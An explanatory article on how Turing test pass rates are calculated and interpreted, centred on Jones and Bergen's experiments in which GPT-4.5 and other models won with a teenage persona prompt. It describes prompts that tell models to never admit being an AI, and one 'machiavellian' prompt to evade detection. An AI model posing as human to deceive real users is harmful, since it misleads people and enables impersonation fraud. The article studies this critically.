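# Turing test pass rates: how they change over time and what they measure

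## The imitation game and how a pass rate is calculated

In the Turing test, a person converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and called it the imitation game. Philosophers have disputed the substitution ever since. Contest organisers and psychologists have run the game, first with chatbots that followed hand-written rules and more recently with systems like the one behind ChatGPT. They usually report a pass rate, which is the share of games in which a person judges the machine to be human.

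A pass rate of 50% can mean different things in different experiments. The calculation depends on whether people were asked to choose between a human and a machine or to judge whether a single partner was human.

### Turing's proposal

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions them to decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can also claim to be the woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

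Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers still use the word for any participant, human or machine, who answers the questions. The interrogator asks the questions live and then gives the verdict. "Judge" is a wider term for anyone who gives a verdict, including people or programs that only read a finished transcript.

All communication is by typed text. Turing's ideal was a teleprinter between two rooms, so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator. He saw an advantage in separating a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, since a machine should not lose because it lacks human skin. Witnesses may boast of their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

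Text conversations still carry clues besides the meaning of the words, such as the speed of replies. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, 105621, comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. An immediate, correct answer would reveal that the respondent was a machine. Experimenters now slow their machines down for the same reason. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) delayed each reply by one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character, plus a random amount.

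Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that Turing did not settle whether the interrogators should be laypeople or experts, how much the participants should know about one another beforehand, or what incentives they should have. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot adds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that he did not specify the number of games or the scoring method.

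Turing is also vague about the human witness, B, who is a woman at the start of the paper and a man a few pages later. Some commentators have concluded that the machine has to impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, who introduced a 2004 reprint of the paper, thinks this unlikely, because Turing elsewhere has the machine pretend to be a man or simply "imitate a brain". Copeland thinks the game between a man and a woman is there for scoring, with its rate of wrong verdicts setting the standard for the machine. Experimenters have mostly dropped this comparison and set the machine directly against a human who is trying to be recognised as human.

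In January 1952 Turing described another arrangement in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* A jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges "quite a number of times", sometimes facing a real man and sometimes the machine. The jurors should not be experts on machines. They may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, as Proudfoot recounts in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum. Turing noticed that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a man might answer "machine" every time, without proper thought.

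### The forecast for the end of the century

The best-known numbers in the 1950 paper come from a forecast. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" programmers could make a computer play the game well enough that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of "making the right identification". He had in mind computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which by his definition means a billion binary digits, or about 125 megabytes.

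The forecast is modest, since interrogators who are right 70% of the time still do much better than the 50% expected by chance. Some later organisers nevertheless made the remaining 30% a pass mark, although Turing had presented the forecast as his own belief and had spoken of conjecture. In *The Turing Test*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Oppy and David Dowe argue that the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges are adjustable parameters of the test, and that only the prediction fixes them. The test could therefore be a good one even if Turing's prediction about the year 2000 were badly wrong.

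The same goes for the five minutes, which have become the conventional length of a game, although Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing never said a game must have a time limit. On the radio in 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. That is hard to reconcile with the fifty years he gave in the paper unless he was thinking of a stronger performance than misleading an average interrogator three times in ten.

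### Three-party tests

In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must then say which is the human. Jones and Bergen used this format in their 2026 experiments. The interrogator saw two chat panels side by side and, in the two main studies, exchanged messages with both witnesses for up to five minutes.

Take ten invented games. In six of them the interrogator picks the human, and in four the machine.

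- The machine's win rate, which is the name for the pass rate in a three-party test, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.
- Interrogator accuracy, the share of games with a correct verdict, is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

The two figures always add up to 100%, because every vote for the machine is a vote lost by the human witness. For the same reason, 60% is also the average win rate of the human witnesses. The machine's win rate is therefore enough to report the result, and it can be compared with the 50% that interrogators would produce over the long run by guessing. Turing's 70% chance of a right identification corresponds to a machine win rate of 30%. In the 2026 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached 73% under one set of instructions, so interrogators picked the real human in only 27% of those games.

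Ten games would give only weak evidence. If all ten interrogators tossed a coin, the machine would win four games or fewer about 38% of the time, so a result of 40% could easily come from people who had no idea which witness was which. Oppy and Dowe remark that Turing didn't specify a number of trials, and that good evidence for a figure like his 70% would require a reasonably large number. In their five-minute studies, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games across six versions of the machine witness.

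### Two-party tests

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing's 1952 jury worked this way, and his 1950 paper mentions the game "with the player B omitted", which he likened to an oral examination. This format is easier to run because, as Jones and Bergen noted in 2023, the experimenter does not need several people online at once for every game.

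Here are ten more invented games, five with a machine as the witness and five with a human.

| Witness | Verdict "human" | Verdict "machine" | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Human | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The pass rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The human rate, the share of games in which the interrogator judges a real human to be human, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The two rates come from different games, so they don't have to add up to 100%, and here they add up to 120%.

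Accuracy is now a third figure, which mixes the other two. The interrogators were right about three machines and four humans, so they scored 7 out of 10. If m is the share of games with a machine as the witness, then

accuracy = m × (100% − pass rate) + (1 − m) × human rate.

With m at one half, this gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%.

Now suppose the interrogators grow more suspicious and judge only one of the five machines and three of the five humans to be human. They are right about four machines and three humans, which is again 7 out of 10. The pass rate has halved from 40% to 20% because the interrogators answer "machine" more often, even though the machine has not changed and they are no better at telling it from a person. This cannot happen in the same way in a three-party test, because the interrogator has to call exactly one of the two witnesses human.

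A two-party pass rate should therefore be compared with the rate for humans in the same test. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 two-party experiment, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI system, passed in 49.7% of games under its most successful instructions. Interrogators judged real humans to be human in 66% of games, so GPT-4 fell well short of the human rate. In a three-party test, a pass rate so close to 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from the human.

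Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the pair of rates because it depends on the mix of witnesses. Only 793 of the 4,730 games in that analysis had a human witness, so an interrogator who always answered "machine" would have been right about 83% of the time.

Statisticians have a measure that takes out the general leaning towards one answer. It is called discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and it expresses how well judges separate humans from machines. One converts each rate into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, and subtracts:

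d′ = z(human rate) − z(pass rate).

For the first set of verdicts, with rates of 80% and 40%, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For the suspicious interrogators, with rates of 60% and 20%, it is 0.25 − (−0.84), also about 1.1. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, whether both are 30% or both are 90%.

### Language models, prompts and ELIZA

Most machines in recent tests are large language models, such as GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it uses those patterns to build its replies piece by piece. Developers usually train it further with feedback on its answers.

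A prompt is the written instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. The model generates each message from the prompt and the conversation so far. Jones and Bergen argue that a Turing test needs some prompt, because a model without one would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI. In their plainest prompt in 2026, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as the rules of the game and recent news.

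A persona prompt tells the model which character and writing style to adopt. The most successful one in the 2023 experiment described somebody young and "kind of sassy" who types mostly in lower case, rarely writes a full sentence when a word or two will do, and is "pretty bad at math". Turing's imaginary machine similarly disguised itself by adding slowly and making mistakes.

ELIZA is a far simpler program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. The program looks for keywords in what the user types and fits them into a ready-made reply, so a remark about the user's mother may prompt a question about the user's family. It stores no knowledge about the world and learns nothing from the conversation.

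Researchers now include ELIZA, a known weak system, as a manipulation check to test whether the interrogators can detect a machine at all. The check matters most when the machine under test scores close to 50% in a three-party test. Such a score could mean that the machine imitates humans very well, or that the interrogators were bored and chose at random, in which case they would also choose ELIZA half the time. In the five-minute games of 2026, interrogators chose ELIZA over the human 23% of the time, so most of them were evidently paying some attention.

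### What a single pass rate depends on

Anyone who wants to interpret a pass rate, or to compare it with another, needs to know the following about the test behind it:

- the model, including the exact version;
- the instructions in its prompt, and whether they gave it a persona;
- the passing mark, if the experimenters claim a pass, since Turing set none;
- the format, because 50% in a three-party test and 50% in a two-party test are different results;
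- the length of the conversation, in minutes and in messages;
- the interrogators: who they were, what they knew about such machines and what they stood to gain from a correct verdict;
- the human witnesses, who compete with the machine directly in a three-party test and supply the human rate in a two-party one.

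## The model and the instructions it is given

The same language model can do badly or well in a Turing test depending on its prompt. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides the best evidence, from two experiments that used five-minute, three-party tests. GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% when its prompt gave it a character to play, and 36% when it did not. The paper was released as a preprint in March 2025, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026.

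### The five-minute experiments

Jones and Bergen preregistered both experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they could not choose an analysis based on the results. Their main prediction was that interrogators would do no better than chance against models with a persona. They also predicted that the models would do better with a persona than without one.

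The first experiment had 126 participants, all psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit. After analysing the results, the researchers repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These totals leave out 23 people who said they had been in a similar experiment before. The researchers also dropped 31 games in which the interrogator had not exchanged at least two messages with each witness.

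Each participant was meant to play eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, in random order. About three quarters completed all four rounds as interrogator. The software never matched the same two people twice. Interrogators sent the first message in both halves of the split screen. No message could exceed 300 characters, and nobody could paste text into the chat. At the end of each round, the interrogator chose which witness they thought was human, gave a confidence rating and typed a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

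Across the four rounds, an interrogator met one machine from each of four groups:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona;
- LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona;
- one of these two models without the persona;
- ELIZA, or GPT-4o (an earlier OpenAI model) without the persona.

As a result, the two models with the persona played about twice as many games as the other machines, and most interrogators met the same character twice, played by different models. They might have recognised it the second time. The researchers had planned a check for this and found that interrogators were not significantly more accurate at the second meeting.

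### Win rates with and without a persona

These are the results for both groups of participants together.

| Machine witness | Persona | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 254 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 247 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 123 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 141 | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 133 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 125 | 21% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had almost the same pass rate, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either the students or the Prolific workers. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's pass rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18, which put GPT-4.5 ahead by 17 points.

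GPT-4o never played with the persona in these experiments, so its 21% should be compared with the 36% and 38% of the other models without one. UC San Diego's article about the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, instead groups it with ELIZA as a baseline system that performed far worse than the leading models. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party test in which interrogators judged GPT-4o, with a persona, to be human 77% of the time. A two-party rate is not directly comparable, but it suggests that GPT-4o could have done much better than 21% with better instructions.

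### What the prompts contained

The persona prompt describes a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games and is "a bit nerdy and introverted". This person is subdued and relaxed, does not know much about the world, and does not try very hard to convince anyone that they are human.

The prompt then sets rules for writing. The model must never end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe to mark missing letters. Most replies should be shorter than five words. Slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie) is allowed, but not in every other word. The model should sometimes be dry and a little humorous, and should ask questions back, but not every time. It should speak only American English.

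Several of these rules counter chatbots' tendency to write long, correct and helpful answers on any subject. Limited knowledge is particularly useful because a person who can answer everything looks suspicious, while a shy teenager has an excuse for not answering. The makers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that predates large language models, similarly presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine.

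In the version without a persona, the plain two-sentence instruction to convince the interrogator took the place of all this.

The rest of the text was the same in both versions. It contained the rules as the human players saw them, a description of the chat window, and advice to keep most messages under 30 characters, avoid unusual symbols, guess if asked about the weather, and never admit to being an AI. The models that scored 36% and 38% therefore already had a good deal of help. The comparison measures what the character and its writing style added to that help, and a model with no guidance at all might have done worse.

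Both versions also supplied facts that a person would simply know. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and has no clock or window. The researchers therefore added:

- news from November 2024 to March 2025, including the American election, the Super Bowl and the Academy Awards, and a few current hit songs;
- details of the study, such as the payment on Prolific or the psychology courses then on offer at the university;
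- a first name, drawn at random from the 100 most common male and female names in the United States;
- a city, which was San Diego for the student experiment and a randomly chosen American city for the Prolific one;
- a set of languages spoken in that city;
- the time at which the game started, the current local time and the time remaining, updated before every message.

This information helps the model answer some questions that would otherwise easily expose it as a machine. In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen found that questions about the time or current events were among the more effective at identifying machines. Early in that experiment, the software gave the model every time in UTC, the international standard, wherever the witness was supposed to live.

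### How long the machine waits

So that speed would not give the machine away, the software held back each message for a number of seconds calculated as follows:

delay = 1 + a × (characters in the reply) + b × (characters in the message received) + t

The first term sets a minimum of one second. The second simulates typing, where a is a random number close to 0.3, so each character adds about 0.3 seconds. The third simulates reading, with b close to 0.03. The last term, t, is thinking time, drawn from a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that produces mostly short pauses and occasional longer ones.

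Suppose the interrogator writes "hi there! what have you been doing today" (40 characters) and the model answers "not much just playing lol" (25 characters). Typing takes 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 seconds and reading takes 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 seconds. The thinking time averages about 0.6 seconds. (This assumes that the two numbers Jones and Bergen give for the gamma distribution, 2.5 and 0.25, are its shape and scale. That is the usual order in Python, which they used to build the site.) With the first second added, the reply arrives after roughly 10 seconds.

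A reply of 250 characters would take nearly 80 seconds, about a quarter of the game. The delay therefore penalises machines that write long replies, and the persona's short replies benefited from arriving sooner. Apart from this effect, the delay cannot explain the gap between 36% and 73%, because the same formula applied to every machine, including ELIZA.

### Why the best prompt needs a fresh test

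The researchers first ran an exploratory study of 5 prompts and 7 language models on turingtest.live, a website where members of the public could play the game. The 19-year-old persona prompt and the models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B performed best, and the researchers used them in the main experiments.

Picking a winner in this way is sensible, but the winner's score in the exploratory study is likely to be too high. If 35 combinations of prompt and model all had a true win rate of 40% and each played 50 games, a typical score would differ from 40% by about 7 points through luck alone, and the highest score would average about 55%. Reporting only that score would suggest that the winning combination beats chance, although it is no better than the other 34. Its score would most likely drop back towards 40% in a new set of games.

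The main experiments used new games and new participants, and the researchers had fixed the prompt and hypotheses in advance. None of the 254 games behind the 73% pass rate was used to select the prompt, so luck in the exploratory study cannot have inflated that figure.

GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate comes from one prompt, which the researchers chose because it worked. It does not show how the model would do with a typical persona, since the main experiments did not use the other four prompts. A better prompt may also exist, since five is a small sample of the possible prompts. Jones and Bergen ask how far their results depend on this prompt, and call for more systematic work on what makes a prompt effective.

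### How much prompts differed in 2023

In their earlier two-party experiment, in 2023, Jones and Bergen tried many prompts with GPT-4 on the same public website. In their first analysis, of 1,405 games, the pass rate ranged from 6% with a prompt they named Foxtrot to 41% with one named Sierra. ELIZA passed 27% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did with several of the prompts. The researchers then lightly edited Sierra to make it less informal. The new version, Dragon, described the sassy young character with bad spelling and reached a pass rate of 49.7% in 855 games.

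The 6% rests on one success in 17 games, so the true rate could have been as high as about 29%. The prompt was used in so few games because the software favoured prompts with a good record when it chose a machine for the next game. A prompt that began badly seldom had a chance to recover. Results in the middle of the range are more reliable. A prompt named Juliet reached about 25% in 63 games, which is too far below Dragon's 49.7% to be chance.

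The unsuccessful Juliet prompt described GPT-4 as a "ruthlessly machiavellian" artificial intelligence with a deep understanding of human psychology. It listed ways people recognise machines and included instructions to use every device to avoid discovery. It also sensibly recommended typing errors and a nonchalant tone. Dragon, which did better, described a young person who was chatting for fun and would not really try to convince anybody. Giving the model a character may work better than giving it a strategy, but the two prompts differ in too many other ways to be sure.

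The researchers often could not tell what made a prompt effective. Small edits had unexpected results, and changes similar to those that had improved the Sierra prompt did not help other prompts. More spelling mistakes tended to raise the pass rate. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, had no consistent effect.

Dragon was also the best of many prompts. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) retested a slightly adapted version in a preregistered two-party experiment with new participants from Prolific, each of whom played once. GPT-4 passed in 54% of 100 games. Its pass rate had not fallen, as expected given that the earlier rate came from 855 games, enough that luck was unlikely to have affected it much.

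GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, did surprisingly well in that experiment. In the first analysis, from 2023, its pass rate with its best prompt had been 14%, based on only 21 games. With the adapted Dragon prompt it reached 50%, and the researchers could not distinguish it statistically from GPT-4, although they had predicted a difference. The earlier players had come from social media and could play repeatedly, so the change in participants may explain part of the increase. About 100 games per model may also have been too few to detect a moderate advantage for GPT-4. Even so, the better prompt seems to have raised the pass rate more than switching to a newer model would have. The later three-party experiments suggest the opposite, because GPT-4.5 clearly outperformed LLaMa with the same persona.

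### Whether the pass belongs to the model

The research team worked out that a laconic teenager would be convincing and wrote that persona for GPT-4.5, with help from Sydney Taylor, whom they thank in the preprint. One can therefore ask whether the model or the people who wrote its persona passed the test.

In the 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's occasional successes are also due to the person who programmed it, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They added that being so easy to change with a prompt is arguably what makes such models flexible enough to pass as human.

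In the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen drop the phrase but still argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs programming or instructions of some kind, and because further training could replace the prompt. They add that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons. In place of the remark about flexibility, they concede that it is "nevertheless significant" that the models failed even though they had useful information, including that they were in a Turing test. To them, this suggests that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviour will seem human unless told. In UC San Diego's article, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

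The concession makes the later version more convincing, because some of the arguments for the prompt are stronger than others. The point about trivial failure justifies telling the model about the game and its goal, but not giving it a persona, since the plain prompt already contained that information and the models still lost most of their games. The comparison with ELIZA is a better argument, and it even understates the case for the language models. ELIZA's script supplies the wording of its replies, whereas the persona prompt contains no answers to anything an interrogator might ask, so GPT-4.5 had to produce every reply itself, in character and to the point.

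The argument from further training is harder to assess. If OpenAI trained a model to chat like this teenager, the model would need no persona prompt. But people would still have chosen the behaviour, and would have specified it through training instead of a prompt. Jones and Bergen take this to show that it doesn't matter which method is used. A sceptic could agree and still argue that in both cases the insight into what seems human came from people.

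Some may also suspect that the persona is just a collection of superficial tricks. Missing full stops and five-word answers hide the usual marks of a chatbot and give the interrogator little to examine. Jones and Bergen concede that this suspicion has some support, since linguistic style was the most common kind of reason for a verdict, at 27%. They reply that the machine is compared with a real person in every game and must seem more human than half of these people. (The preprint said "each real person", which would have required a win rate of 100%.) They conclude that tricks alone could make a model fail but not succeed.

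That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If interrogators judge mostly by style, a machine with the right style might beat a human witness without being good at much else. Giving the same persona to a much weaker language model in a three-party test would help check this, but the experiments did not do so, and GPT-4o played only without the persona. The possibility is worth taking seriously because GPT-3.5 had a 50% pass rate in the two-party test of 2024.

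For somebody worried about impersonation online, the 73% is the right figure because it measures the model together with its prompt, and a fraudster can write a prompt too. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans, and a paragraph or two of plain English was enough in his experiments. The 36% is more informative about how well a model understands what makes people seem human.

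Even the 36% may underestimate that understanding. Developers train chatbots to be polite, thorough assistants, and Jones and Bergen suggested in 2023 that such training may encourage generic replies. GPT-4.5 may have had the knowledge it needed but kept its usual style because nobody instructed it to change. A direct test would be to ask the model to write its own persona and then use it in the game. None of the six machine witnesses in the five-minute experiments did this. The later 15-minute replication doesn't answer the question for newer models either, because GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, played only with the human-written persona.

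## What counts as passing

In the two-party test of 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of its games and real people human in 67% of theirs. Jones and Bergen called this a pass. Researchers use at least four passing marks, and GPT-4's result meets two and misses two.

| Passing mark | GPT-4 in 2024 (54% of 100 games) |
|---|---|
| At least 30% | pass |
| Not significantly below 50% | pass |
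| At least the human rate, here 67% | fail |
| Significantly above 50% | fail |

"Significantly" has a technical meaning here. The researcher assumes that the true rate is exactly 50% (the null hypothesis) and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%.

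### The 30% mark

The 30% mark comes from Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, turned the forecast into a target, so that a computer passes if it fools the judge 30% of the time. The organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society announced a pass on the same basis. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) describes 30% as Turing's original benchmark and applies it to an experiment in which visitors to a science festival tried to tell AI-written art criticism from human criticism.

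Jones and Bergen consider 30% arbitrary, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) rejects it as "too low a bar". ELIZA's results support them. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 five-minute games with Prolific workers in 2026, or 27%. Since such an old program came within three points of 30%, reaching that mark cannot show that people have trouble recognising a machine.

### The 50% mark and the human rate

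The 50% mark follows from the format of a three-party test, but not from that of a two-party test. Jones and Bergen used it in a two-party test in 2024 because it indicates that interrogators are no better than chance at identifying the machine, which matters to anyone who wonders whether an online contact is real. But the interrogators judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4 (p = 0.017), so they could tell the two apart to some degree (discriminability, d′, was about 0.34). The paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, is therefore correct if passing means reaching 50%, but not if it means being judged human as often as real people are.

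In 2023, Jones and Bergen called parity the more stringent criterion but worried that it might be unfair, since the machine has to deceive while the humans need only be honest. That added difficulty is a reason to admire a machine that reaches parity, but it doesn't justify lowering the pass mark, because it has no bearing on whether interrogators can tell the machine from a human.

*The Meta-Turing Test* proposes a much stricter standard for two-party tests, under which a machine passes only if no judge identifies it as a machine. It suggests that this may be too strict and that deceiving 90% of the judges might be enough. Real people were judged human 66% and 67% of the time in these experiments, so they would fail by either standard.

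The strictest standard applied to three-party results is a win rate significantly above 50%. Jones and Bergen know of nobody who has proposed it as a requirement, but they test for it because it gives a firmer statistical result than a rate close to 50%.

### Giunti's absolute and relative criteria

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, proposes an absolute criterion that covers both two-party and three-party tests. To pass, a machine must be at least as likely to be judged human as a real human is. In a three-party test, this means a win rate of at least 50%, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. In a two-party test, the machine must at least match the rate at which interrogators recognise humans, which nobody knows before running the experiment.

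Giunti's relative criterion measures how close a machine comes to the threshold. It divides the machine's pass rate by 50% in a three-party test, or by the human pass rate in a two-party test. Giunti calls the result a "degree of humanness". Turing's 30% gives 30/50 = 0.6, which Giunti regards as acceptable but not optimal. GPT-4 reached 49.7/66 = 0.75 in 2023 and 54/67 = 0.81 in 2024.

ELIZA's 23% in the 2026 games gives it a degree of humanness of 0.46, which is high for such a simple program. In two-party tests, the ratio also depends on how suspicious the interrogators are. When they became more suspicious in the invented two-party games, it fell from 40/80 = 0.5 to 20/60 = 0.33, although d′ stayed the same.

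Giunti also insists on separating the criterion, which concerns a probability, from the data, which give only a count. Linking the two takes a proper statistical test. His example is an experiment published by Restrepo Echavarría in 2025, in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 three-party games. Restrepo Echavarría calculated that interrogators who were guessing would have just under a 1% chance of getting exactly nine right, and concluded that there was less than a 1% chance of error in saying that ChatGPT-4 does not pass.

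Giunti finds two mistakes in this. The first is treating the probability of the data if the machine passes as the probability that the machine passes. The second is counting only the outcome of nine correct answers. The test must count every outcome at least as unlikely, which adds ten, one and no correct answers. The four outcomes together have a probability of 22/1,024, or 2.1%.

The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 1% level, which Giunti uses because Restrepo Echavarría's argument relied on it. His claim that the data do not allow anyone to reject a pass is too strong for readers who accept the 5% level. He is more persuasive when he argues that ten games can establish little. Even at the 5% level, the results are compatible with interrogators being right anywhere from 56% to 99% of the time, and so with a degree of humanness between 2% and 88%.

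### Why a rate near 50% is weak evidence of equality

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgements. An experiment can only estimate that mean, and a small one estimates it imprecisely. This is a problem for the pass mark "not significantly below 50%", because a machine can meet it simply by playing few games.

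For example, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific workers, or 42%, with a p-value of 0.09. It technically passed under the rule, although interrogators picked the human in most games. At the same win rate, about 110 games would have been enough for it to fail. Jones and Bergen do not claim that it passed, because it did significantly worse than chance among the students.

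In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) claim a pass on a small sample. They ran a three-party test in Finnish in which each of 36 participants questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail. Under their preregistered rule, it would pass if the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. Seventeen verdicts were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were counted as undecided because the participants were so unsure.

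The researchers scored accuracy as the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so guessing would score about zero. The average was 0.03. Given the spread they report, the data are compatible with values from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, and a score of 0.36 would mean that interrogators are right about 68% of the time. If interrogators were actually right 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would detect a difference from guessing only about one time in four. The model may well be as convincing as the researchers conclude, but 36 verdicts are too few to establish that.

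The same error can occur with the 30% mark. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) reports a modified test that used pictures instead of conversations. In one pair, people recognised the machine-made picture 80.4% of the time. Because this was not significantly above 70%, the paper treats the pair as recognised at the 70% level and concludes that the machine can deceive at least 30% of judges, although the picture deceived fewer than 20% of them.

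### What the ELIZA check repairs

Jones and Bergen acknowledged in 2023 that anyone who reports finding no difference can be told they did not look hard enough, and that even a witness who wrote nothing might score 50% if interrogators guessed. Since 2024, their rule for a pass has required that the model's rate not be significantly below 50% and that ELIZA's rate be significantly below 50%.

This rules out the possibility that everyone was guessing, but many verdicts could still have been guesses. ELIZA won 27% of its games among the Prolific workers. If attentive interrogators never chose ELIZA, all of its wins came from guessers, who would choose it half the time, so as many as 55% of the verdicts could have been guesses.

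Guesses pull every win rate towards 50%. If 55% of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 without a persona were also guesses, its 42% win rate would consist of 27 points from guessers and 15 from attentive interrogators, who would have chosen it in only about a third of their games. This is the worst case, and the share of guesses was probably lower, since many people gave a reason for choosing ELIZA, such as that an AI would not be so rude.

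The check also does not show that the experiment could detect a small difference. ELIZA's win rate was 27 points below 50%, a gap that 60 or 70 games will reveal almost every time. If a machine with a true win rate of 40% played 108 games, as LLaMa did with the students, its result would not differ significantly from 50% in about one experiment in three. With a true win rate of 45%, this would happen about three times in four.

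ELIZA is also a limited check because people who can recognise it may still lack the skill to recognise a language model. GPT-4o without a persona is a better check, because it writes fluent modern English and interrogators still chose it as the human only 21% of the time. But they may have recognised its style and had no other way to identify a language model. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) argues that standard Turing tests confuse answers that are equivalent to a human's with answers whose differences the observer can't detect. It therefore proposes using artificial systems as interrogators alongside people.

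### How many games equality takes

A confidence interval shows how much a result leaves open. The usual 95% interval for a win rate p in n games is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against the students, so p is 0.454 and the interval is 0.454 ± 0.094, or about 36% to 55%. In the 15-minute games it won 84 of 151, which gives 0.556 ± 0.079, or about 48% to 64%. These are the intervals for all the persona results, treating the games as independent:

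| Machine with persona | Interrogators | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | students | 74 of 107 | 69% | 60–78% |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific workers | 111 of 147 | 76% | 69–82% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | students | 49 of 108 | 45% | 36–55% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Prolific workers | 90 of 139 | 65% | 57–73% |
| GPT-5 | Prolific workers, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 59% | 51–67% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Prolific workers, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 56% | 48–64% |

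To show that two things are equal, a researcher must first decide what difference is too small to matter. With a margin of 10 points, the whole interval would have to lie between 40% and 60%, and none of the six intervals does. The standard equivalence test uses a slightly narrower 90% interval, but LLaMa's intervals with the students (37% to 53%) and in the 15-minute games (49% to 62%) still extend beyond the margin.

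UC San Diego's article nevertheless calls LLaMa "statistically indistinguishable" from humans because it scored 56% in the five-minute games. That figure averages 45% among the students, which is compatible with a difference of 14 points, and 65% among the Prolific workers, which is significantly above chance. Neither group's result shows that LLaMa was equal to humans.

A margin of 5 points requires many more games. The interval is widest when p is 50%, where its half-width is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Setting this to 0.05 gives n = 384.2, or about 385 games. With that many games, the interval fits inside the margin only if the machine scores almost exactly 50%. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating equality within 5 points when the true rate is 50%, a researcher would need about 860 games under the standard equivalence test.

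GPT-4 came close to 50% in 2023, when it passed in 49.7% of 855 games. The confidence interval, about 46% to 53%, puts its pass rate within 5 points of 50%. This is the most precise 50% result in this research, but the test was two-party and humans passed 66% of the time, so interrogators could tell GPT-4 from a human.

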